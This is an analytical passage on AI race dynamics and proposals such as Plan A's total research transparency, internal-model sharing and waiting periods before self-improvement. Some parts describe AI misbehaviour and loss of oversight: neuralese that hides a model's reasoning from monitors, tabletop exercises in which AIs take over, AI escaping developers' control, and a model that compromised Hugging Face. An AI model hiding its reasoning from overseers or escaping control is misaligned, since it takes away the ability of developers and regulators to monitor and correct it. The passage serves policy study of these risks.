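Four of the main inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project: the 18 months, the 75%, the number of companies, and a 40% risk under a strict safety regime. Gan presents them as a scenario, not as estimates, and also runs the model with a full-speed risk of 25%. In that run, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, and the contest accounts for 44% of the difference, less than the hazard externality does.

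The argument that publication ends the race is mostly for people who already think the race is very dangerous, because the result weakens a lot if the danger is much smaller. Gan notes that AI researchers in surveys give median risks of 5 to 10%, though the risk during a very fast takeoff should be higher than a general estimate. V shrinks in proportion to the hazard. At a 5% risk, a month of delay at racing speed is worth only 0.31%, barely more than the 0.25% lost by waiting. With V scaled this way, labs that published everything would still put about a quarter of their computing power into research and finish in about 22 months. At a 10% risk, they would take a little under three years.

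Gan also chose the contest sensitivity, κ, rather than estimating it, so that racing labs would spend exactly 50% on research, as they do in the scenario. The model therefore shows only that a contest this strong would be enough to explain the labs' assumed speed, not that the contest causes it. With κ half as large, the labs spend 8% on research, take 29 months and face a 49% risk. With κ twice as large, they put everything except the safety share into research.

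The result also depends on how patient the labs are. When every finding is published, the discount rate is the only reason left to hurry, and the model sets it at 3% a year. Companies that depend on investors' money may be less patient. At 9% a year, publishing labs would choose the second row of the table, which takes 55 months and carries a 12% risk. At 33% a year, they would take about 37 months and face a 33% risk, which is still much slower and safer than the race.

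The model leaves out revenue during the takeoff, so a lab earns nothing from the 45% of its computing power that serves customers, or from having a better product in month six. Including this revenue could weaken or strengthen the incentive to race. Selling more of the current AI model would make a slow pace easier to accept, but better AI models bring in more money, which is a reason to build them sooner.

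In the model, all three labs have the same chips and none can buy more. This is a more serious simplification, given how much computing power protects a lead. If the labs could buy more chips, they might still race to build data centers after publishing their findings, and that race could be expensive and fast even if nobody had any secrets.

The labs also cannot react to each other during the takeoff, since they choose their research shares only once. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the firms are level, both pause as long as their AI is not too far ahead of safety, and both race once it is. Two labs can therefore be cautious for a while and then race, which cannot happen when each picks a single speed. What the firms know about each other's progress also affects whether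 they can keep to a slow pace.

### How much secrecy brings the race back

Gan lists three ways real publication would fall short of the ideal: it could come late, labs could keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read what labs publish.

Delaying publication gives a lab an equally long head start. In the model, a four-month head start, which is close to many recent estimates of the open-weight lag, raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 40%. The gain is modest, but it is available to every lab for every finding, so each lab has a reason to hurry.

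Private research is a bigger problem, because the temptation is greatest when everyone else is slow. Suppose two labs keep to the 69-month pace while the third secretly spends half of its computing power on research from the start. In the model, the third lab finishes in 18 months and wins the prize about 96% of the time, but it also raises the risk of catastrophe from 6% to about 40%. Even after allowing for that risk, its expected payoff is about 1.4 times what it would get by cooperating. This calculation ignores the chance that someone notices during those 18 months. But it does mean that a publication rule cannot rely on the labs' self-interest for enforcement and needs inspectors who can find a hidden research program.

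Foreign labs could read every published finding and add private work of their own. Limiting publication to domestic labs would require keeping the findings from leaking abroad even though every domestic lab had them.

Labs are also unlikely to publish everything unless a rule requires it. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models labs that care about their lead over their best rival. Such a lab opens its work only if the help it gets from outsiders is worth more than the help its best rival gets from reading it. A lab far behind often meets this condition, since its findings do little for the leaders. The leaders usually have more to lose by publishing. This pattern fits DeepSeek's openness and OpenAI's secrecy reasonably well, and it means labs are least likely to voluntarily share the findings most useful to rivals.

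Restraint by a single lab achieves much less than a rule for everyone. If one of the three labs in Gan's model drops to a research share of 0.06%, the others slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule brings. Spending more on safety without limiting speed also disappoints. With 25% of computing power going to safety in every lab, the racing labs put all the rest into research, and the risk is still 54%. (For the same reason, Gan expects little effect on speed from the White House's September 2026 accord on AI safety.)

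### More competitors, and racing for a prize nobody should want

Publication makes it easier for new firms to enter, since they can start from everyone else's results. In Gan's ideal case this does no harm, because the number of labs cancels out. But the number of labs matters a great deal in the secret race, and probably in a leaky version of publication too. In the secret race, going from two labs to three to four raises the hurdle from 5.0% a month to 8.3% to 10.6%, the research share from 11% to 50% to 95%, and the risk from 53% to 75% to 81%.

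These figures assume that the total danger is fixed and that an added lab takes over part of it, so each lab has less to worry about. If each lab brings its own danger instead, adding labs beyond the third can make every lab slow down. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also found that more competition is more dangerous, using a different kind of model. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at a wide range of mental work, and divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed and less into safety.

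They also found that a firm that reaches AGI can expect to gain from it only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the danger is so great that reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that firms do this "because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation, yet keep building it.

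*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) goes further, arguing that making the catastrophe worse does not deter anyone. Two players decide when to deploy AGI, and if either one's system fails, both lose everything. Because the loss is the same for both, it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. In Gan's model, the danger slows the labs somewhat because delay gives safety research time to work. Waiting does not protect Tan's players in this way, since the rival may deploy in the meantime.

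One remedy Tan proposes is to share the prize, so that the second player gets a large enough part of the winnings. Publishing every finding might partly achieve this if it let the loser sell a similar product. But Tan assumes that the first AGI gives its owner lasting dominance, and in that case the loser might have no chance to use the published findings.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

A lab that can learn from its rivals has a reason to hold back, and the models above mostly leave this out. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms whose AI products may be unsafe. Each can release its product now, or test it first and release it later if it passes. If only one firm releases now and its product turns out to be safe, it keeps more than half of the market after its rival arrives. If the product turns out to be unsafe, the firm pays for the damage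 and withdraws it.

Some invented numbers in their formulas show how the outcome can change. Let the whole market for a safe product be worth 1 in each of two periods, and let an unsafe release cost 1, with two firms splitting either amount if they release together. Suppose tests always work, and the products are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. The last four columns give one firm's expected payoff:

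| Chance product is unsafe | Share an early firm keeps | Both release now | Only this firm releases now | Only the rival releases now | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 90% | 0.175 | 0.305 | 0.045 | 0.225 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 55% | 60% | 0.175 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.225 |

In the first row, each firm does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the usual model of an arms race. In the second row, the product is slightly more dangerous, and each firm prefers to do whatever the other does. Both can wait, but if each expects the other to release, both will release. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out. In the third row, a firm that releases early keeps only 60% of the market, and waiting is better whatever its rival does.

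Disclosure could move firms from the first row to the third by helping latecomers win back customers. But it could also make the firms' products more alike, which Choi and colleagues found makes a race to the bottom more likely. If similar products are both safe, the firms will have to share the market later, so a head start is worth more. If the products were unrelated, the firms in the first row would behave like those in the second, and could both wait. Gan's model doesn't include this effect of similarity.

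Similarity also makes a rival's release more informative. When a firm's own tests are poor, it may prefer to let its rival release first and learn from the result. Both firms can then wait longer than would maximize their combined profit. Someone worried about catastrophe might welcome the delay, but the model covers only products that a firm can withdraw after they do harm, which may not include an AI that has escaped its developers' control.

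### Whether the labs are in a race at all

These models all assume that labs go fast because it serves their interests. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has long doubted this. In a 2023 essay for Time, she argued that the payoffs depend on factors people often overlook, such as how much safety a slower pace buys and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. She wrote that somebody can win an ordinary arms race, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person considers sprinting because somebody else might.

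Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguished what people are doing from what is in their interest. If chess champions play chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, they may be playing hard, but the event is not a chess tournament. Likewise, the fact that labs are hurrying does not show that hurrying is their best move.

Others give more specific reasons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the prisoner's dilemma view, then argues that racing is not in a racer's own interest, because it sacrifices safety, has a smaller upside than people think, and makes opponents more likely to race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, write mainly about the United States and China. They argue that the competition has no finish line, that a leader's discoveries quickly help its rivals, and that customers can easily switch to another model. They accept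 that self-improving AI might create a lasting lead, but expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent it.

The short lags between rival labs support Arbel and Tokson's claim about how fast knowledge spreads. The evidence on profits is less favorable to them, since many customers pay extra for the best model. Grace's argument also has a gap, as she pointed out in 2023, because researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care very much which company wins, even if the rest of the world does not. Speed could therefore be a good bet for the people making the decision even if it is a bad one for humanity. The labs' behavior doesn't settle the matter, because executives who warn of disaster while hurrying toward it could be making a mistake or be in the position that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe.

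If Grace is right, the effect of disclosure depends on why the labs are hurrying. Labs that hurry only because each expects the others to, as in the second row of the table above, mainly need assurance that their rivals will wait, and publishing methods does not provide it. Labs that hurry out of habit, ambition or a mistaken belief about what winning would bring might not respond to a change in the payoff.

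That would undo Gan's result, in which publication slows the takeoff only because the labs see that speed is no longer profitable and cut their research almost to nothing. If they publish everything but keep using half of their computing power for research, and pooling their work removes all duplication, Gan's formula for the finishing date gives a takeoff of about 12.5 months, compared with 18 in the secret race.

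## The AI Futures Project's proposal to make all AI research public

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to limit AI progress, and their labs publish nearly all of their research as part of the deal. The group calls this Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan relies on the agreement to slow progress, and does not count on labs slowing down voluntarily once speed no longer benefits them. In the scenario, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) arrives in 2040. The group thinks it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

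Daniel Kokotajlo described the plan's four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Governments would stop AI from rapidly improving itself, labs would make their research public, and many companies in many countries would catch up with the leaders. If the deal collapsed, the computing power built under it would be destroyed, so that nobody would start a new race with far more chips than before.

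The two governments don't trust each other, so each must be able to check what the other is doing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes how the governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips, use sales records to find the existing ones, and move them all to data centers that both sides can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. Each country still regulates its own companies.

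### What would become public

Plan A separates the data centers that serve customers from those that develop new models. Customers' conversations would not be published. In the research centers, one database would hold the model weights, much of the training data and some technical settings, and nobody could look inside it, including the lab's own researchers. A second database would hold everything else, such as code, experimental results and the models' written reasoning. Anyone could request material from it, and anything that left the data center would also go into a public archive.

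Besides reading the research, anyone could buy computing time in a research center and get the same access as a lab's own staff. They could run experiments on a half-trained model, for instance, or ask an AI to search the records and report on what a company was working on.

The proposal would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, mainly to stop anyone from smuggling out the weights. This limit alone looks too loose for models of roughly today's size, because a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, could be sent out in less than 12 days. Alexander writes that smuggling out the weights would take decades, but that would be true only of a model hundreds of times larger. However, a thief would also have to hide the weights in data that anyone could inspect.

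Total research transparency goes well beyond disclosure of findings, because rivals would see experiments while they were still running. They could then anticipate a discovery that could still surprise them if labs only had to publish on the day they made it.

### Why a lab might not bother to pursue a dangerous idea

The group's best example of how sharing algorithms would weaken the incentive to race is neuralese. A model using neuralese would pass its internal numbers directly from one reasoning step to the next instead of writing out a chain of thought that researchers can monitor. This might be more efficient (Kokotajlo supposes a fivefold gain for the sake of argument), but people could not read it. Ajeya Cotra's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all told METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that they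 did not use such designs.

When research is secret, each lab has a reason to research neuralese because a rival might be doing so. If all research is public, a lab can see that nobody is making a serious attempt. It then has little to gain from making one itself, because it would lose the ability to monitor its own model and its competitors would immediately share any advantage. If only government auditors can see the research, labs again have a reason to pursue neuralese. A lab that had started might even try to persuade the auditors that neuralese was harmless, hoping to keep the advantage to itself.

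This example combines the effect of a smaller prize gap with reassurance for labs that hurry only because they expect others to. Open records of current experiments would reassure these labs much better than disclosing finished methods would.

The argument works less well for a method that every lab would like. If neuralese cut the cost of running a model by four fifths, all the labs would save money, and those with the most chips might gain the most. No lab would have much reason to develop it alone, but they might all lobby for permission to use it.

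### A second line of defense

Plan A therefore has governments limit algorithmic progress directly. They can ban research they consider unsafe, and they steer labs toward improving models with more computing power instead of new algorithms. The group describes the change in incentives as a second layer of defense behind these limits. Romeo Dean, one of the plan's authors, seems to rely on it even less. According to a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Dean said on a podcast that the "load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" has to come from regulation. This position is more cautious than Gan's result, in which publication alone slows the labs to the pace they would choose together.

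The group wants transparency mainly to improve regulation. Officials today depend heavily on experts inside the companies they are trying to regulate, because few others have seen the latest research. If the evidence were public, academics, rival companies and courts could check a company's claim that its model was safe, and more researchers could work on making models safe. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely way for Plan A to fail is for regulators to approve a dangerous AI by mistake.

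The second reason is to prevent abuses of power. A company or government could secretly train a widely used AI to favor its own interests. Public training records would make this much harder to hide.

Cotra, who works at METR, supports the first of these reasons from experience. METR had recently spent months assessing the risk that AI companies could lose control of their models. It had to justify each question in advance by tying it to a specific danger, so it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss the material, and when they could finally consult others, new considerations quickly came up. She argues that with total research transparency, outsiders could discover problems they hadn't thought to ask about, and checking whether a company was following a rule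 would be almost trivial.

Her case doesn't need the incentive argument. Even if labs raced just as hard after publishing everything, outsiders would still understand the risks better.

The group has also tried versions of Plan A in tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In one, governments cut the computing power available for AI development but couldn't see how labs used what remained. Few people could work with the models, so safety research made little progress. After a couple of years a new US administration lifted the limits, and the AIs eventually took over. Kokotajlo recalled this happening about twice. The exercises are games run by people who already favored the plan, so they are better evidence of how a deal might fail than of how likely it is to fail.

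Openness could also discourage some safety research. A lab might avoid testing its models for bad behavior if it had to publish embarrassing results. The group acknowledges this problem and expects it to be smaller if only auditors and other companies see the results.

### Four regimes and how much they would leak

The group compared total research transparency with three alternatives. Under filtered transparency, research takes place inside a secure area that staff can enter and leave, and auditors from both countries decide what to report. Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors live on site and can't communicate with the outside. The third alternative is to stop large-scale AI research altogether.

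For each option, the group estimated how much algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects, meaning secret AI programs that break the agreement:

| Regime | New models allowed | How well informed public debate about safety would be | Progress leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Yes | Very | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Yes | Depends on how much auditors remove | About 47% |
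| Algorithmic security | Yes | Not informed | About 14% |
| Shutdown | No | No new models to debate | None, as no new algorithms are found |

The group calls these figures very rough and says its members are not security experts, but the figures help explain why it accepts so much leakage. Researchers can leave with algorithms in their heads, so nearly half would leak even under filtered transparency. Publishing everything would add about 20 percentage points.

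How much those percentage points matter depends on how one measures progress. Suppose that better algorithms make AI research 100 times more efficient, and that the percentages apply to orders of magnitude. A covert project would then gain a factor of about 22 under total research transparency, 9 under filtered transparency and 2 under algorithmic security. On this reading, a covert project gains more than twice as much under total transparency as under filtered transparency, which is a considerable drawback to weigh against better public debate.

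Even total research transparency leaks only two thirds of progress, because the rest is hard to copy. It lies in huge collections of training tasks, software designed around particular chips, or methods that work only at very large scale. In the scenario, regulators steer labs toward this kind of progress so that covert projects benefit less.

That creates a problem for the incentive argument, because a competing lab may also be unable to copy what a covert project can't easily copy, especially if it is in the closed database. A lab could still build a private lead in training data, and regulators would be encouraging it to try. The prize gap would shrink, but some of the race would probably move from algorithms to data.

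### Would publishing really slow anyone down?

Another commenter thought the group's announcement had overstated the effect on research, because being first is still profitable. Total research transparency partly answers this objection, because a rival that watched the original experiments could start training its own model the same day. But a lab with more chips or more customers would still earn more from the same method. Nevin Freeman, who interviewed Dean on the podcast, suggested that the chance to publish could motivate researchers more than keeping findings secret would, and Dean reportedly found the point compelling.

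A third critic in the same discussion argued that the approach is backward. The critic wrote that most advances in AI came from labs that shared their knowledge, as Google did when it published the transformer, and that the way to slow the field would be to stop researchers from sharing.

AI research can be open and still progress quickly, as it did in the 2010s. That decade is weaker evidence about Plan A, because labs published voluntarily, no government limited what they did next, and they could keep later discoveries to themselves, as OpenAI and Google eventually did. The critic's point is strongest against transparency without government limits, which could either slow progress or speed it up.

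Bostrom feared that openness would leave no lab with enough of a lead to be careful. Plan A tries to avoid this with limits that slow every lab at once. If those limits failed while publication continued, his worry would apply in full. He viewed openness about a developer's goals more favorably, and Plan A's public training records would be far better evidence of those goals than a company's own statement.

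Much therefore depends on how quickly regulators can act. One commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a dataset that turns out to make its AI smarter. By the time American and Indian officials have discussed it, European and American labs have copied the technique. Warning signs appear a month later, and officials need another month to bring the matter to a busy president. The commenter doubted that such regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two, and thought governments would be better at controlling physical objects such as chips.

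In the scenario's own example, set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results on an AI that keeps learning after its release, and everyone notices immediately. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell until they agree on one. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), the blogger 1a3orn objected that this agreement provides only information, when an international agreement is supposed to include a procedure for settling disputes. Kokotajlo replied that even this would be a significant improvement on the present, and invited others to propose something better.

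### Help for covert projects and open-weight models

Any covert project would get published methods immediately, and nobody could take them back. The group's main remedy is to prevent dangerous algorithms from being discovered, but it also relies on hidden chips being scarce. Alexander reports the group's calculation that a country secretly using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage. One important algorithm could make that time much shorter, which is why the plan depends so heavily on limiting research.

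Open-weight models pose a more immediate danger because anyone can already download them. The commenter who raised the first-mover objection also worried that new techniques could make these existing models too dangerous. The reply that quoted Dean did not take a view on this.

The worry seems reasonable given DeepSeek's R1, for which a now-public training method greatly improved an existing model's mathematics. The group opposes releasing weights partly because altering a finished model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. By the same logic, a newly published method could be most dangerous when used by people who already have a good model. Plan A's chip controls would limit what they could do with it, but might not stop a technique that needed little computing power.

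### Who would agree to it

Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher who used to work for the UK government, objected to forcing labs to publish. The AI Futures Project's reply, *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), quotes his view that such rules "explicitly seek to neuter commercial incentives and weaken property rights". The group agrees that its policies would cut the labs' profits dramatically compared with an unrestricted race, at least in the short run, and considers a weaker incentive to develop algorithms an advantage of the plan.

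Krier also argued that algorithms have become less important relative to computing power. This is in tension with his first objection, because publishing algorithms that matter little would take little from the labs. But it would also do little to stop the race, which is a problem for the group's proposal.

The labs' likely resistance is a practical problem whoever is right. Cotra notes that the plan would force some of the world's most powerful companies to wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system of outside auditors, which METR is helping to develop, but thinks anything less than full transparency would make it harder to know whether to trust AI.

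Kokotajlo himself told 80,000 Hours that total research transparency was probably the least likely part of the plan to happen, and that some of his co-authors thought more ordinary auditing would be enough. He and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance. There is some sympathy for the general direction inside the labs. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Boaz Barak as loving the plan's push for more transparency and wider access, though he did not agree with everything in it.

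An earlier model, from Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), shows why a leading country might share its technology with a laggard, which drops out of a dangerous race in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they are not building weapons.

The leader in an AI race can offer to share technology with a laggard that promises not to race. Suppose that winning is worth 100, the laggard has a 20% chance of winning, and racing costs it 5, so racing is worth 15 to the laggard. If the shared technology is worth 17, the laggard does better by accepting. The leader gives up 17 but raises its own chance of winning from 80% to 100%, which is worth 20, and both sides avoid the danger of the race. But if the shared technology also helps the laggard to race, it may accept the technology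 and then break its promise.

Plan A offers China a similar trade. China accepts limits on its AI development, and in return the United States stops pulling ahead and lets China see American research. 1a3orn doubts that China would feel it needs this trade, since it leads in many other technologies and may not believe that a lead of several months in AI could be decisive. In Stafford and Trager's arrangement, the leader can punish a laggard that breaks the deal by refusing to share anything more. Under Plan A the research is public, so the United States could not cut off China without ending publication for everyone. This may be one reason the plan needs the harsher threat of destroying data centers.

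### Keeping research secret, or stopping it

The critic who blamed open publication for AI's progress wanted governments to treat AI research more like nuclear secrets. Only people with security clearances would learn about advanced methods, and sharing them would be a serious crime. American and Chinese officials would be constantly present in each other's labs.

Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions could have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Another objection in the same discussion concerned trust between the two governments. If inspectors from both countries learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, each government could secretly run it on hidden chips. The critic conceded that this would still be very bad news, and mainly wanted secrecy to delay such a discovery.

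Secrecy alone would also leave labs with an economic incentive to race. If labs could continue their research but not share it, each would keep its head start for longer, and the gap between the rewards for winning and losing could grow. A ban on publication removes the incentive only if governments also stop the research or take away the profit from it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes to stop the research. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used to train any model and restrict dangerous research. People would keep access to existing AI. Inspectors would enforce the cap by tracking chips and checking how their owners used them. Labs would have little reason to look for better algorithms they were not allowed to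 use.

The AI Futures Project considers a shutdown a serious alternative to its plan. Its main objection is that a shutdown agreement would probably break down eventually, and the race would resume with too little learned about safety. Kokotajlo said he would lean much more toward a shutdown if he were convinced that such deals could last for decades. MIRI's Nate Soares worried that people and AIs working together on safety under Plan A would settle on wrong answers and push ahead. He still thought the plan had some value, because it might produce evidence alarming enough to persuade world leaders to shut AI development down.

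## Proposals to share unreleased models with rivals or the public

Total research transparency would require labs to publish how they build their models. Several narrower proposals from 2026 would let labs keep their methods secret but regulate the use of a finished model before its release to outsiders. During that period, the lab's own researchers can use the model to help develop its successor, while rivals have only weaker models.

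### What a lab gains from a model nobody else has

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how much this could be worth. After 11 weeks at the company, METR's staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If both figures are right, Anthropic's pace without AI's help would be only about 1.2 times the old one. Both figures are uncertain. The first ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other labs' models.

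Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". So Anthropic thinks rivals could learn something useful even from an outsider's account of its progress.

Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure for their own work in a March 2026 survey, The Decoder reports. The median estimate among 130 employees was that Claude Mythos Preview, then unavailable to the public, had raised their output fourfold, though Anthropic thinks the true figure is lower.

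A rival still gets some of this benefit, because it has its own models and can usually buy Anthropic's public ones. The advantage depends on the internal–public gap, the difference between the best model a lab's staff can use and the best one it sells. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* (November 2026) calculates this gap from a chart in METR's assessment. The chart uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. From late February to late September, the staff's best model was on average about 5 points ahead of the public's, or 5.4 counting the period when Anthropic had withdrawn its public model Fable. The chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, so a small team may have had it earlier.

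In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, technology podcast host Patel (2026) expects the gap between labs' internal and released models to grow. If a lab's models improve twice as fast, the same delay before release produces twice the gap. Patel thinks the delays will also get longer, because releasing a model takes safeguards, legal work and extra training in tasks such as slide design, none of which helps the lab build the next model. Labs may also worry that each release will threaten more jobs and provoke the government.

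Long delays before release are not new. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. But GPT-4 could do far less AI research than current models can, so having it before release was worth less.

A leading lab also has reason to keep its best model internal because a release could help a fast follower. Suppose a lab uses each model to build the next and sells access to the third. A rival can buy that access and use the model to build a fourth, without paying to develop the first three. The leader then pays most of the development costs and the follower ends up level or ahead, even though people often describe automated AI research as a way to lock in a lead.

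The leader can avoid this by selling a weaker model, limiting how much outsiders can use it, or blocking its use for AI research. The fast follower would also need enough chips to run many copies of the model as researchers and then train a successor. Google probably has enough, but MiniMax might not. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect leaders to stop selling their best models than to expect their leads to disappear.

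### Making labs share with their rivals

A September 2026 proposal called internal model transparency would require any lab that lets its own staff use a model to also serve it to researchers at other labs.

The case for it rests on an imagined contest in which Google DeepMind concentrates on science and Anthropic on coding. DeepMind's Gemini starts out better at scientific research, but Anthropic can use its better coding model to build a new Claude that beats Gemini at science too. Because a lead in coding can turn into a lead in anything, a lab that neglects automated AI research will eventually fall behind in every field.

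If labs had to share unreleased models with rivals, DeepMind's researchers could use the same coding model, Claude, as Anthropic's. If DeepMind also had better data about scientific work, which it would not have to share, it could use Claude to build a better science model than Anthropic could. Each lab would then have a reason to let others pay for the best coding model and to spend its own money on things it could keep to itself, such as data. This would slow automated AI research even though the rule would not require a slowdown.

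The firms in Doraszelski's model also held back when copying was free, but they didn't stop working. AI labs have a further reason to keep building coding models because customers pay a lot for them. The rule would remove only the part of the payoff that comes from doing research with a better tool than anyone else has.

Sharing an unreleased model would probably also speed up the field at first. Suppose the leader's internal model doubles the speed of its research, while two rivals of the same size work at 1.5 times the normal speed with weaker models. Together, the three labs do as much research as five labs at normal speed. If all three had the better model, they would do as much as six, and would have to cut their effort by a sixth to return to the old total. The rivals would get the better model immediately, while decisions to invest less in coding might take a year or more to have an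 effect. Laggards that rejoined the race would also make a slowdown harder to negotiate, since more labs would have to agree to it.

A lab that didn't want to share could serve a weakened version of its model or charge more than any rival would pay. A regulator could detect a weakened version by giving the internal and shared models the same tasks. Prices are harder to police because the lab can't use the chips that serve a rival for its own research, so even a fair price could be very high when chips are scarce.

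Supporters consider the rule much easier to enforce than total research transparency. Inspectors would only have to confirm that outsiders could use the same models as insiders, without watching researchers or experiments. This seems too optimistic, because a lab could run an undeclared model in its own data center. To find it, inspectors would need much of the access that the rule is supposed to make unnecessary.

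One advantage of the rule is that a single country could adopt it, although foreign labs could then keep their models private. It would also let outsiders test internal models for safety. OpenAI used the model that compromised Hugging Face only for internal research, so safety teams at other labs had no chance to find its problems beforehand.

### Making every lab wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would let a lab keep a new model to itself but would include a speed limit on automated AI research. After training a significantly more capable model, a lab would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

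A waiting period does not change the prize gap. Like the common rule in Gan's model, it slows every lab at once, so no lab has to give up its place in the race. The lab whose models contribute the most to its research would lose the most time.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported the AI Futures Project's estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are medians of wide distributions and are based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab might advance in steps too small to trigger it.

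A rough calculation shows why the later milestone slips further. Suppose that progress is proportional to the ability, C, of the model that researchers are using, and that the rule keeps this model D months behind the newest one:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = g\,C(t-D).$$

Ability then grows exponentially at a rate λ that satisfies λ = g·e^(−λD). The table shows how long ability takes to double under different waits, with invented starting speeds:

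| Doubling time with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 3-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.3 months | 7.8 months |
| 1 month | 1.3 months | 2.4 months |

A three-month wait slows gradual progress slightly but cuts the pace of very fast progress by more than half. The wait therefore has most of its effect late in a takeoff, when developers are also likely to be most tempted to break the rule.

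Anthropic has adopted a short version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping up a 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

The company also postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes this as a shift from November to January. The postponement is longer than the 14 days, but the AI Futures Project's model estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so much of the work that would have followed the training run can still go ahead. Lifland thinks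 the model slightly underestimates the delay.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He wants AI development to stop, and assumes for the sake of argument that self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six such waits would add up to a 12-week delay, even if all useful work stopped during each wait. Lifland's estimates are even lower, presumably because researchers can keep using the previous model.

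Investors don't seem to have expected the commitments to cost much. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Amodei says the commitments show what a law could require. He argues that a company can do more to pull others toward safer practices when it is leading, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

### Releasing a model before using it

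Patel supports the waiting period but would require the model to be publicly available throughout it, so no lab could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Brinton proposes a simpler rule that labs use only publicly released models for internal research. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 AI Futures Project note that slightly predates both essays, also favored public release before internal research use, at least for models close to automating AI research.

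Claude Mythos makes a convenient test case. Anthropic's staff began using the first version on February 24, 2026, and the public still couldn't use it four months later. Suppose that a lab finishes such a model on day 0, releases it on day 120, and has rivals who must obey the same rules:

| Rule | Owner can use it for AI research | Rivals can | Owner's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 0 | Day 120 | 120 days |
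| Internal model transparency | Day 0 | Day 0 | None |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Day 14 | Day 120 | 106 days |
| Amodei's wait, 90 days | Day 90 | Day 120 | 30 days |
| Brinton's rule | Day 120 | Day 120 | None |
| Patel's rule | Day 210 | Day 210 | None |

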